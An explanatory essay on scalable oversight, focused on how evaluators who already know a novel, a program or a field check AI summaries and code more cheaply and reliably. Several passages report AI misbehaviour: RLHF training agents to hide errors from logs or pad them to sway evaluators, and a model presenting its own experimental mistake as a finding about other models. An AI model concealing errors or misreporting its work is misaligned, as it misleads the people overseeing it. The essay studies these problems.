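# Using people who already know the material to check AI work

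## Why some AI work is costly to check

Developers collect people's judgements of AI output to train and measure models, and users have to decide whether a given summary or program change is good enough to keep. Almost anyone can judge a short answer to a common question in a minute or two. To judge a summary of a long novel or a change to a program of half a million lines, an evaluator must first know the novel or the program. Learning it may take days, while the judgement itself takes an hour.

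One response is to ask people who already learned the material for their own reasons. Readers of the novel have this *prior context*, and so do the program's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept into it. An *informed evaluator* has prior context. A *fresh evaluator* has to learn the material for the evaluation or judge without it. The *acquisition cost* is the time or money it takes to learn the material, and a *verdict* is one evaluator's judgement of one piece of work.

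### How human judgement enters training

Verdicts matter most where a model learns from them. The standard way to train a model on verdicts is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and use them to train a reward model, which predicts what people would prefer. Finally, the language model writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to favour answers that score well.

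The reward model gives each answer x a single number r(x). In the usual version, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, and an answer that leads by 2 points has about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores until the formula fits the choices people made. The reward model is useful because it can then score far more answers than anyone could read. It also passes on the evaluators' mistakes. If they consistently prefer a fluent summary to an accurate one, fluent summaries get high scores and the language model learns to write them.

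*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that training for human approval removes the errors people notice, so the errors that remain are mostly those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

RLHF no longer dominates training as it did in 2023. When a computer can check the answer, as it can for many math and programming problems, developers now also train on the result. Lambert calls RLHF "just one piece of post-training", the work that follows a model's initial training on text. But developers still use human preferences. In its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that it engages workers through outside platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

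*Scalable oversight* refers to the problem of supervising AI whose work people cannot easily check, and to the methods meant to solve it. Definitions vary. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) uses the term for tasks that take a lot of time or expertise to evaluate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) uses it for supervising systems more intelligent than humans. The difference matters here because a model need not be more intelligent than its evaluator to write a book summary the evaluator cannot judge. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) studies a case closer to the book summary: people could still supervise the model, but only a few can do it well, or each full evaluation takes too long.

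### Skill, time and knowledge of the material

An evaluator may lack the skill to judge the work. *Crowdsourcing*, or hiring many non-specialists for small tasks, works for labelling simple images but, according to *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), fails for questions such as whether health advice is clinically appropriate. Hiring a specialist often solves this, but not always. Bowkis and colleagues describe research tasks on which even expert judgement is systematically flawed. They note that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in a luminiferous aether, a medium for light waves, without good evidence for it.

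An evaluator may instead have the skill but not the time. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, largely alone. In 2026 he had AI agents translate its 535,496 lines from one programming language, Zig, into another, Rust, in 11 days. Few people could have been better qualified to judge the result, but in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) asks how anyone reviews a proposed change that adds more than a million lines. At ten lines a minute, reading them once would take almost 1,700 hours. Sumner read samples of the output and otherwise relied on a test suite with a million assertions and on AI reviewers told to look for faults.

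The remaining obstacle is not knowing the particular material, which people who have already read it don't face. Even a careful reader with a free afternoon can't tell whether a summary leaves out the ending of a novel they haven't read. Wu and colleagues hired readers who took over 12 hours on average to finish a book. Searching the text for keywords doesn't replace reading it. In *LongEval* (2023), a study of how people check long summaries, almost all annotators reported that they had to read the entire source first to understand the plot and work out who was who.

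Experiments on AI debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one, show how to separate the judge's skill from the judge's knowledge. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) distinguishes a judge who is a weaker model than the debaters from one who only lacks access to a text the debaters can read. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) likewise compares tasks in which only the debaters can read an article to tasks without an article.

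The distinction seems to affect the results. In the earlier work that Carro and colleagues review, debate beat a single AI adviser when the judge could not see the source text. When no text was hidden, debate did not consistently beat having judges answer the question alone. These comparisons use different baselines, so they are weak evidence that debate mainly makes up for missing knowledge. Carro and colleagues' own experiment is evidence against that explanation, because debate raised human judges' accuracy on unfamiliar scientific topics from 41.3% to 57.6% even though no text was hidden. The gain is real, but 57.6% is still close to the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

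Developers can also split the material into pieces that people can learn quickly. Wu and colleagues had a model summarise short passages of novels, then summarise the summaries until it had covered the whole book. Evaluators compared each summary only with the text directly beneath it. Wu and colleagues estimate that working from whole books would have cost over 50 times as much per data point. But checking a passage on its own can let errors through. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character is asked for "their hand", meaning a dance, and the model's summary described a proposal of marriage. An evaluator who had only the passage could have missed the error too. To assess the finished summaries, Wu and colleagues still paid two people to read each of 40 books in full.

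Training an AI on feedback from people who lack the knowledge to check its work is risky. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) illustrates this with a deliberately simple model in which an AI agent carries out commands on a computer and the human evaluator sees only a log. RLHF can teach the agent to hide errors from the log, so that the evaluator overrates its work. It can also teach the agent to produce needlessly long logs, so that a sceptical evaluator does not underrate it. Someone who judges a summary without having read the book is in a similar position, because they cannot see what it leaves out.

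### Wei Dai's guess about Gemini 1.5

In 2024 Google released Gemini 1.5, a model that could take in a million *tokens* (words or fragments of words) at once. Google's technical report said the training included reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI alignment, asked in an online comment how that could have worked. A million tokens is about 750,000 English words, the length of seven or eight 100,000-word novels. At Wu and colleagues' figure of 12 hours per novel, one rater would need about 90 hours to read a single input of that length.

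Dai guessed that Google had used raters who already knew all the material, on a narrow range of inputs, because paying people to read diverse long inputs from scratch would cost too much. The model would then have generalized to other kinds of long input. Dai considered this the optimistic explanation. The pessimistic one was that developers had not invested enough in scalable oversight, or that its methods were unworkable or too expensive.

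Dai was guessing about a laboratory's practice and offered no inside evidence. There are other ways to train such a model. One reply suggested that laboratories were relying on what models learn from shorter inputs, and proposed paying for perhaps a thousand very expensive judgments on long ones. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) calls human annotation of long inputs "largely impractical" because reading them is tedious and slow. Meta relied mostly on examples generated by earlier versions of Llama 3. For the later stage of training on preferences, it used only short inputs and found no harm to performance on long ones. This doesn't show what Google did, but it makes Dai's explanation less necessary. Dai's reasoning about cost is better supported than the guess, since Meta started from the same problem.

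Researchers who study book summaries have also found them costly to check. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025) limited its human evaluation to summaries of one book because hiring several people to read and understand more books would have been too expensive. *FABLES* (2024) avoided this expense by recruiting people who had already read the books.

### What a verdict costs

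A small model shows when prior context is worth looking for. Let A be the acquisition cost in hours, e the time for one check once the evaluator knows the material, and n the number of checks that one evaluator makes on the same material. A fresh evaluator then costs

A/n + e

hours per verdict. An informed evaluator skips the learning, but somebody has to find them. If finding them takes S hours, the cost per verdict is

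S/n + e.

Wu and colleagues' timings for short passages fit the first formula well. Reading a passage took 2.5 minutes, and comparing two summaries of it took 1.5. With three comparisons per passage, the reading time came to about 0.8 minutes per comparison, so each comparison took about 2.3 minutes in total instead of 4.

Suppose the material takes a working week to learn, so that A = 40, with S = 5 and e = 1. The last column of the table shows how many times a fresh evaluator's hourly rate an informed evaluator can charge before they stop being cheaper. This multiple is 1 + (A − S)/(n × e), if an hour of searching costs the same as an hour of a fresh evaluator's time.

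| Checks per evaluator (n) | Fresh, hours per verdict | Informed, hours per verdict | Break-even hourly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 6 | 36 times |
| 5 | 9 | 2 | 8 times |
| 35 | 2.14 | 1.14 | 2 times |
| 200 | 1.2 | about 1.03 | 1.18 times |

The informed evaluator saves A − S = 35 hours in every row, but this is a smaller share of the total when there are more checks. With five checks, it cuts the cost by more than three quarters, which would justify paying a scarce specialist several times the ordinary rate. With 200 checks, a rate 20% higher cancels the saving, and a developer may as well hire someone suitable and pay for the week of study.

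So a fresh evaluator is worth reusing when many checks fall on the same material, but prior context helps more when each of many materials needs only a few checks. Training tends to involve many materials, because a model meant to handle any long document needs feedback on a wide range of them. Suppose a developer wants 5,000 verdicts. If they are spread over 1,000 documents, with one evaluator making five checks on each, fresh evaluators need 45,000 hours and informed ones need 10,000. If they all concern one large program and 25 evaluators make 200 checks each, fresh evaluators need 6,000 hours and informed ones need 5,125.

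A developer also can't raise n freely, because repeated verdicts on the same material provide overlapping information. Wu and colleagues accepted more correlated data in exchange for faster collection. Raising n also doesn't reduce e, which can be large. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* cites annotation costs of $200 to $250 per book for ten hours of work, on top of the reading.

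Knowledge also goes stale. A published novel stays the same, but a program under development may change every day. Suppose an evaluator must spend R hours catching up after every m checks. The fresh evaluator's cost becomes

A/n + R/m + e,

and the new term does not shrink as n grows. With R = 4 and m = 10 it adds 0.4 hours to every verdict, so that at 200 checks the fresh evaluator costs 1.6 hours. A maintainer who follows the program anyway still costs about 1.03. For changing material, then, prior context can be worth having even when there are many checks to make. People whose knowledge has lapsed fall in between. Someone who read the novel three years ago may need R hours to refresh their memory, and remains the cheaper choice as long as S + R is less than A.

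The form of AI work affects how much effort it takes to check, as Sumner's translation of Bun into Rust shows. He wanted the new code to look like a mechanical copy of the old, with the same architecture, partly so that his team could still maintain it. A freer rewrite might have been better Rust, but less of what the team knew would still have applied.

### Who already knows the material

The model treats all informed evaluators alike, but what they know depends on how they came to know it.

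Users know the material from reading or using it, which may not teach them how it was made. Someone who has read a novel can tell whether a summary gets the plot right, and someone who works with a program every day will notice when a familiar feature stops working properly. But the same user may never have seen the source code, and then could not tell whether a change to it will cause problems next year.

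Domain insiders are people who work in the material's field, such as researchers on a problem or clinicians in a specialty. They know the earlier results, the usual mistakes and much that nobody writes down. They often also have the skill needed to check the work, so skill and prior context are easy to confuse. But an insider may not know the document being checked. A cardiologist still has to read a new 300-page trial report before judging a summary of it, though this takes less effort than it would for someone outside the field.

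Maintainers know how a project's parts depend on one another, what changes people have tried, and what broke. Their ordinary work keeps this knowledge current.

Authors know what they meant, which alternatives they rejected and why. A research paper's author can often see at once that an AI summary has mistaken a side remark for the main result. But because authors also know their own intentions, they may read into a passage something that other readers won't find there. One person can hold several of these positions. Sumner is an author and a maintainer of Bun, but he was still partly a fresh evaluator of the million new lines of Rust.

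## How familiarity changes a reviewer's judgement

Software teams judge changes to large programs mostly through *code review*, in which other developers read a change before it becomes part of the program. Review tools record who commented on which lines and which files that person had worked on before, so researchers can compare reviewers who already knew the code with reviewers who were seeing it for the first time. People wrote most of the code in these studies, but the reviewers, like someone checking AI work, had to understand how a change fitted into a much larger program.

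### How code review works

A developer uploads a change to a review tool, usually with a short description of its purpose. The tool notifies the reviewers and shows them the old and new code side by side. Reviewers comment on particular lines, for example to point out an error, suggest a clearer name or ask what a function is for. The developer replies or uploads a revised version, and this repeats until enough reviewers approve. On GitHub, a website where many projects keep their code, developers call a proposed change a *pull request*.

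Code review grew out of formal inspection meetings, for which everyone prepared in advance. Reviewers now work separately and when it suits them, but review is still time-consuming. Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford (2015), in *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*, put the time spent at about six hours per developer per week, and the median wait for all necessary approvals at about 24 hours.

A reviewer who is new to a file is seldom new to the whole program, and may have worked on neighbouring files for years. Comparing reviewers within a project therefore probably understates how much a complete outsider would lack.

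### New and returning reviewers at Microsoft

Bosu, Greiler and Bird (2015), in *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews*, classified about 1.5 million comments from five Microsoft projects as useful or not useful. Among reviewers who had never reviewed the file before, 32–37% of comments were useful, depending on the project, compared with 65–71% among those who had. The useful share rose until about the fifth review, then levelled off between 70% and 80%.

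Most of the gain came early. Czerwonka and colleagues, who also used Microsoft's data and shared an author with the larger study, report 33% for reviewers new to that part of the code and 67% by the third review. By the fourth, reviewers had reached the project's long-term average. If this holds elsewhere, a developer choosing evaluators need not insist on the people who know the material best, because someone who has worked with it a few times may do nearly as well.

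Having changed the file before made less difference:

| Project | Useful comments, reviewer had never changed the file | Useful comments, reviewer had changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Azure | 66% | 74% |
| Bing | 60% | 71% |
| Visual Studio | 66% | 70% |
| Office | 67% | 72% |
| Exchange | 62% | 63% |

Reviewers who had changed a file ten times did no better than those who had changed it once. The figures in the middle column are far above the 32–37% for first-time reviewers, so most of the comments counted there must have come from people who had already reviewed the file. Bosu and colleagues note that many teams have new developers review code before letting them change it. The table therefore mostly compares people who knew the file with people who knew it somewhat better, and it doesn't show that people learn less from writing code than from reviewing it.

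In four of the five projects, the share of useful comments also rose over a reviewer's first year at the company, from 60% to 70% in Visual Studio, and then stayed fairly stable. Reviewers from other teams did slightly better than the author's teammates in all five projects, though the difference was mostly under 1.5 percentage points.

None of this comes from an experiment. Teams choose their reviewers and may stop inviting people whose comments were poor, so those who review a file five times may have been better reviewers from the start. This would be *selection bias*, an error that arises when the people observed differ systematically from those of interest. To separate it from learning, researchers would have to follow the same reviewers from their first review of a file to their fifth.

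### What counts as useful

Bosu and colleagues built a program to classify 1.5 million comments, which were too many for people to read. They first asked seven developers to rate comments on their own recent changes. The developers valued comments that identified errors or suggested improvements. They had little use for praise, false alarms, or questions that a reviewer asked only to understand the code. The researchers then labelled 844 more comments themselves and looked for signs that a program could detect. The best sign was whether the author later changed the code within one line of the comment. The next best was the status of the discussion, such as "Resolved" or "Won't Fix". In tests, the classifier was wrong about one time in six.

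If those errors were random, they would make new and returning reviewers look more alike, so they could not explain the gap. The definition of "useful" is a bigger problem. A first-time reviewer has to ask questions, and a question often leads to no change in the code. Suppose a newcomer and a veteran each point out two faults, and the newcomer also asks four questions that lead to no change. The newcomer scores 33% and the veteran 100%.

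Authors may also act more readily on a comment from an established colleague. Czerwonka and colleagues observe that people's roles and standing in a team influence the outcome of a review, so some of the apparent benefit of familiarity could be deference to the people who have it.

The measure also gives every useful comment equal weight. A comment that corrects a variable's name counts as much as one that prevents a crash, and the first kind is much more common. Czerwonka and colleagues report that only about 15% of comments indicate a possible defect, let alone one serious enough to block the change. At least half concern maintainability, meaning how easily developers can understand and alter the code later. Returning reviewers' comments could therefore be useful twice as often as newcomers' without catching many more of the serious faults.

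Some indirect evidence suggests that experienced reviewers comment more on faults. In *Leveraging Reviewer Experience in Code Review Comment Generation*, Lin, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to write review comments, giving more weight to examples from reviewers who had a larger share of the project's past changes and reviews. The model identified 129% more functional problems (problems with what the code does) than an earlier model trained with all comments weighted equally. This result measures the model's comments, so it is only a hint about the reviewers' own accuracy.

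### Faults that reviewers let through

Another approach is to start from the faults and ask who had reviewed the code. Thongtanunam, McIntosh and colleagues (2016), in *Revisiting Code Ownership and its Relationship with Software Quality*, examined six releases of two large open-source systems, Qt and OpenStack. For each module (a directory of source files), they calculated how much of the recent work each developer had done. A developer's share of the writing is

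changes the developer wrote / all changes to the module.

A developer's share of a module's reviewing is their total review credit divided by the number of changes to the module. Each change carries one credit, split equally among its reviewers. Someone who wrote one of a module's 40 changes and was one of four reviewers on each of four others has a 2.5% share of both the writing and the reviewing. Thongtanunam and colleagues treated a share of 5% or less as minor involvement.

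Modules were more likely to have defects after release when more of their contributors had done little writing or reviewing. This held in five of the six releases, after the researchers controlled for the module's size, the amount of recent change and how widely the changes were spread across its files. People also seem to get to know code just by reviewing it. Between 67% and 86% of a module's contributors had reviewed its changes without writing any, and modules without defects tended to have more people who wrote little but reviewed a lot.

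These figures don't isolate the effect of bad reviewing. People with minor involvement wrote some changes and reviewed others, so the defects may have come from their code. A difficult module might also attract many occasional contributors and have many defects for reasons unrelated to reviewing.

Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, compared 516 Chromium OS reviews in which somebody caught a security defect with 374 in which reviewers approved a change that contained one. Reviewers who had taken part in a larger share of the file's earlier reviews were more likely to catch the defect (odds ratio 1.83). Those who had done more reviews across the whole project were slightly less likely to catch it (odds ratio 0.99). Paul and colleagues suggest that people who review a great deal may grow tired or spend less time on each change.

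Reviewers in this sample caught all 53 uses of functions known to be dangerous, which they could recognise from a line or two. They caught only 8 of 66 access control faults, and 3 of 65 cases in which the program used a resource after releasing it or letting it expire. To find faults like these, a reviewer often has to understand how distant parts of the program work together.

The proportions are not true catch rates, because the researchers found the caught defects by searching review comments for keywords and the missed ones in a bug tracker. But the contrast is large, and it's discouraging because reviewers mostly missed the faults that knowledge of the wider system should help most to catch. Either they lacked that knowledge or it was not enough.

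### Why the OpenDev results differ

Bosu's later study with Turzo, *What Makes a Code Review Useful to OpenDev Developers?* (2023), did not reproduce the Microsoft result. Turzo and Bosu hand-labelled 2,500 comments from Nova, a project of the open-source community OpenDev (formerly OpenStack). A comment scored zero if the code's author rejected or ignored it. Otherwise, it received the average rating, on a scale up to 5, that OpenDev developers had given to examples of its type. A comment about a missing validation check scored 4.50, and one about spacing or layout scored 2.71.

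Neither the number of times a reviewer had reviewed the file (p = 0.63) nor the share of its code they had written (p = 0.55) was significantly linked to this score. The sample is much smaller than Microsoft's, but that doesn't explain the lack of a significant link. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of ten times as many earlier reviews runs from −0.05 to +0.09 points, whereas an effect as large as Microsoft's, where the share of useful comments roughly doubled, would be more than a point.

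One possible reason is that Bosu and colleagues reported simple percentages, while Turzo and Bosu held 14 other factors constant. One of these factors, the number of files the reviewer had contributed to the project, was associated with higher scores. People who know a file well usually know the project too, so project knowledge may explain some of Microsoft's gap. If so, the OpenDev result is evidence against picking reviewers by file, but not against prior context in general. However, even project experience mattered little, since ten times as much of it added only 0.13 points, and all 15 factors together explained less than 3% of the variation in scores.

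The Chromium OS results also count against this explanation, because familiarity with the file still helped after Paul and colleagues controlled for experience across the project. But they studied only security defects. A third of the Nova comments concerned documentation, and a reviewer can often improve the wording of an explanation without knowing much about the code. Familiarity with a file may help people find deep faults while making little difference to the average comment.

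The OpenDev study partly fits this. Turzo and Bosu also examined the types of comment reviewers made. Reviewers who had written more of the file made fewer comments that asked questions, offered praise or discussed the design, relative to those that pointed out a functional fault (odds ratio 0.45). Reviewers with more experience of the project raised fewer false alarms relative to functional faults (0.84). Bosu and colleagues had already suspected that newcomers at Microsoft scored badly because they asked questions and reported problems that did not exist.

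At Microsoft, nearly all of the gain came between a reviewer's first look at a file and the next few. If first-time reviewers wrote few of the Nova comments, fitting a single slope to the whole range of experience could hide a similar jump. Comparing first-time reviewers with everyone else in the Nova data would test whether there is one.

Reviewers who know the material often know its author too, and the evidence on how this affects their reviews is inconsistent. In OpenDev, comments were slightly less useful when the reviewer and author had often reviewed each other's work, but in Chromium OS, such pairs were slightly more likely to catch a security defect. Knowing the author can also bias a reviewer. Danielle Li's study of grant applications at the US National Institutes of Health found that reviewers close to the work were better informed about it but also favoured it.

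There is less evidence about code written by AI. In *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, Farrag (2026) searched 92,042 comments on AI agents' pull requests for references to something in the project outside the change, such as an existing function the agent could have reused. At least 6.5% of the comments appeared to contain one, and the true share is probably higher because the search missed many references. Reviewers whom GitHub listed as associated with the project made such comments no more often than other people (odds ratio 0.89, interval 0.68 to 1.17), although a reviewer with prior context would be expected to point out code the agent had overlooked. GitHub's label is a crude sign of what someone knows, but a developer who used it to recruit informed evaluators would have little reason to expect more comments of this kind.

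### Checking answers from a model that knows more

A code reviewer usually knows some things that the person who wrote the change does not. Reviewers of AI work may lose that advantage. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic had people answer difficult questions with the help of an unreliable chatbot. They did better than either the chatbot alone or people without it, so it seemed that non-experts could catch a model's mistakes just by questioning it.

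Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, re-examined the transcripts and suggest a simpler explanation for one of the two tasks, a test of factual knowledge. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. Those who answered correctly had sent the model fewer messages, 4.5 on average against 5.6, and participants did best when they sent none. This fits the explanation, but it would also happen if harder questions simply led to longer conversations. The pattern did not appear in the other task, where the stories were too long to read in the time allowed and participants had no knowledge of their own to rely on.

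A little arithmetic shows why such an advantage shrinks. Let k be the share of questions that the person can answer reliably, and m the model's accuracy on those same questions. Someone who answers what they know and otherwise defers to the model will beat the model by

k × (1 − m).

A reviewer who knows 20% of the answers can raise accuracy by correcting the model on those questions. If the model already gets 75% of them right, accuracy rises by 5 percentage points, and if it gets 95% right, by 1 point. The reviewer never has to find a flaw in the model's reasoning, so they add nothing once the model gets all of those questions right. Recchia and colleagues therefore argue that this strategy gives no meaningful oversight of more capable models.

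The longer version of the paper, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), describes a first experiment with 192 participants who mostly lacked the relevant knowledge. They answered two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. On their own, participants were right 55% of the time. After talking to GPT-3.5 they reached 71%, but the model alone scored 75%.

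Questioning the model sometimes helped. In 72 cases, a participant gave the right answer even though the model had been wrong when asked directly. Only one of these participants reported having already known the answer. In 40 of these cases, the participant had got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer from several of its replies, or both. These successes were too rare to make up for the times people talked themselves out of a correct answer.

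The main experiment gave people more time. Each of 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions over several weeks. They first estimated how likely each answer was, then saw GPT-4's answer, knowing that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research. The people with this list were right 73% of the time and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 itself was right 75% of the time, so participants would have done about as well by accepting every answer.

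Research also made people more confident in the model's answer when that answer was wrong, though less so than when it was right. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs. Some participants said they had concluded that the AI was correct because they found nothing to contradict it. A newcomer may not know to look for a missing exception or complication that someone who knows the subject can sometimes notice.

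The experiment did not compare informed evaluators with fresh ones, and the researchers caution that the bias may be weaker in expert judges. They asked participants about their medical, legal and language experience and found no significant link with performance. But they looked for an advantage across all four subjects combined, so the questions on law and Lojban would dilute any advantage a nurse had on the questions about surgery.

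Both models date from 2023. Current models can recall far more of the facts that such questions test, so a person can add less. Prior context may not lose its value as quickly, because m is the model's accuracy on the things the evaluator knows. A model can read a published novel as well as any person can, but it may have no way to find out why a project's maintainers rejected a similar design last year. If they discussed the decision in writing, an agent with access to the project's records could find it, but often only the people involved will remember.

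## AI work judged by readers, maintainers and scientists who knew the material

Since 2024, several groups of researchers have checked AI work with the help of people who already knew the material. Some recruited readers or maintainers to judge the work. Others asked scientists for questions the scientists had already answered, so they could compare an AI's answers with known ones.

### Readers of new novels

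*FABLES* examined how often AI summaries of novels were true to the book. It avoided famous novels, whose readers would have been easy to find, because the models had probably seen those novels and other people's summaries of them in training. Instead, the researchers used Upwork, a website for hiring freelancers, to find 14 people who had read English books published in 2023 or 2024. They then bought the books those people listed, 26 in total.

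Five models summarised the books, and GPT-4 split the summaries into short, self-contained claims. A reader marked each claim about their book as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify. They explained each choice, quoted the book where they could, and commented on each summary as a whole. They could search the full text. A reader was paid $200 to judge the five summaries of one book, which took about 11 hours on average. In total the readers judged 3,158 claims for $5,200, or about $1.65 per claim.

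Having already read the books saved the readers an estimated 6 to 12 hours per book. The books averaged about 121,000 tokens, or roughly 94,000 words, which would take a newcomer a little over 6 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Wu and colleagues' readers took about 12 hours per book. Adding 6 to 12 hours of reading to the 11 hours of checking gives 17 to 23 hours, so having read the books beforehand saved between a third and a half of the time. At the readers' rate of about $18 an hour, paying newcomers to read all 26 books would have added between $3,000 and $5,700.

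The checking still took about as long as the reading would have, or longer. Each claim took over five minutes on average, and finding quotations seems to have taken much of that time, though nobody seems to have timed it separately. One reader could tell "right away" whether an abstract claim was true, but struggled to find the passage that best proved it. Another felt that 20 or 30 quotations would fit some claims. The readers gave evidence for all but 107 claims, and a typical entry was about 150 words long. A developer who wanted only the verdict might need much less of the readers' time, but wouldn't be able to see why a reader had rejected a claim.

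Half of the unfaithful claims that the researchers analysed took indirect reasoning to refute. In one summary, a character was under pressure to join the family business, but in the book his father bribes people to get him his dream job. A newcomer might well find the father and the job with a keyword search, but would then have to piece together what was going on. The readers also often complained that a summary had left out something important, and already knowing the book probably helped them most in noticing these omissions.

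The models' scores are now out of date. About 90% of Claude 3 Opus's claims were faithful, the highest share of any model, compared with about 70% for the weakest.

For *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), Karpinska, Thai and colleagues recruited readers in the same way but had them write pairs of claims about 67 books, 63 of them new. One claim in each pair was true, and the other was false but otherwise nearly identical. The researchers tested whether models given the whole book could tell the true claims from the false ones. Of the models tested in 2024, GPT-4o did best, getting both claims right in 55.8% of the pairs it tried.

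To check the labels, Karpinska and colleagues hired six more people, each of whom had read one of the same books, and gave them 152 claims. The new readers agreed with the original label on 148, or 97%. The check cost $285, about $47 per book. If the readers earned the same $18 to $30 an hour as the people who wrote the claims, that paid for about two hours' work on each book, and reading it first would have taken another six or seven. Hiring people who already knew the books therefore saved about three quarters of the time. That is a much larger share than in *FABLES*, mainly because each reader checked about 25 claims instead of 120. The cost model predicts a larger saving when there are fewer checks on each piece of material.

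The 97% shows that people who have read a novel agree about what happens in it, at least when the question has a clear answer. The writers had to produce claims that were definitely true or false, and the researchers dropped or settled unclear ones. Readers would probably agree less about whether a summary had captured a book's themes.

### Maintainers and the changes they would merge

Maintainers' verdicts vary more. In a 2026 trial, four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests. Two of them worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest, all widely used open-source projects. The researchers recruited them by email and paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly.

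The changes came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems reported in 12 open-source projects. A model has to fix each problem, and a program then tests the result. The researchers wanted to know whether the maintainers would merge fixes that had passed. Five models had written the fixes, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The researchers put each fix into a private copy of the project as it had stood at the time and didn't tell the maintainers who had written it, though the maintainers could sometimes have guessed from the style.

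The researchers also mixed in 47 of the original fixes, which people had written and the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. To allow for this, the researchers divided every acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scored 50%. The models' adjusted scores were still about 24 percentage points below their automated test scores. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the fixes that had passed the tests.

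Some of the rejected fixes failed to solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Tests written for one problem can easily miss both kinds of fault, which a maintainer has good reason to notice. The tests seldom rejected valid fixes. For 27 problems, maintainers reviewed fixes that had failed the tests, and they found a valid fix for only one problem.

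The reviewers worked without the automatic checks they normally rely on, and a project's standards may have risen since it accepted the original fix. They also had to give a yes or no to work that may have needed only a small correction. The 68% therefore doesn't mean that maintainers disagree about a third of all good code. On average, they judged the original fixes to be about 90% of the way to being mergeable. When the researchers counted any fix at least 80% of the way there as a success, about 85% of the original fixes passed, but the models still scored only about half as well as on the automated tests. The maintainers seem to have differed from their predecessors mostly over small details, which can't explain the whole gap between the models' scores from maintainers and from tests.

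The adjustment has a weakness. Let g be the share of a model's fixes that deserve to be merged, s the chance that a maintainer accepts a deserving fix, and f the chance that they accept an undeserving one. The acceptance rate is then

g × s + (1 − g) × f.

If all the original fixes deserved to be merged, s is 68%. Dividing the raw rate by s gives g + (1 − g) × f/s, which equals g only if maintainers never accept a bad fix. Suppose that 40% of a model's fixes deserve to be merged (g) and that maintainers accept 10% of the rest (f). The adjusted score would be 49%, higher than the true 40%. The 68% also comes from only 47 fixes, so s could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. A raw rate of 34% could then become anything from 43% to 63%.

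Whether collecting more verdicts on each fix would help depends on why maintainers turned down the original fixes. If they were inconsistent, more verdicts would help. Three maintainers who each accepted a good fix 68% of the time, independently of one another, would accept it by majority vote 76% of the time. If instead each maintainer has firm standards that differ from those of whoever merged the fix, adding votes would average different standards without improving accuracy. The trial can't show which explanation is right, because the two scikit-learn maintainers judged different fixes.

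All five models are now old, and none had a chance to revise its work after a review, as a human contributor would. The gap may be smaller today. The trial is better evidence of what tests miss than of how good current models are.

An earlier randomised trial also relied on people who knew their code well, but it measured how fast they worked. In 2025, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they had contributed to for years. Despite knowing the code, they misjudged how much the AI helped. They took 19% longer when allowed to use AI tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

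In a 2026 follow-up, developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, although the interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. Many participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the estimate probably understates the benefit. Neither trial tested whether the developers could tell good AI code from bad.

### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested AI models on the kinds of work its staff do. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first full round, which covered 11 tasks in areas such as graphic design, short research reports and the planning of experiments. Each of the six models got a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. They had one attempt at each task and no human help.

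Epoch scored the results on the points it would expect a member of staff to get right. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of these points on average. They warn that this does not mean the models are 65% of the way to doing the job, because those points may have been the easy ones. If a person had submitted the results, Epoch would have rejected each one or sent it back for revision.

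One of the errors occurred in a pilot experiment, where GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of other models' output that 22% of the runs returned no answer. The model then presented these failures as a key finding about the other models' abilities. Someone who read only the write-up might well have believed it, but an evaluator who had run similar experiments would be more likely to suspect the limit.

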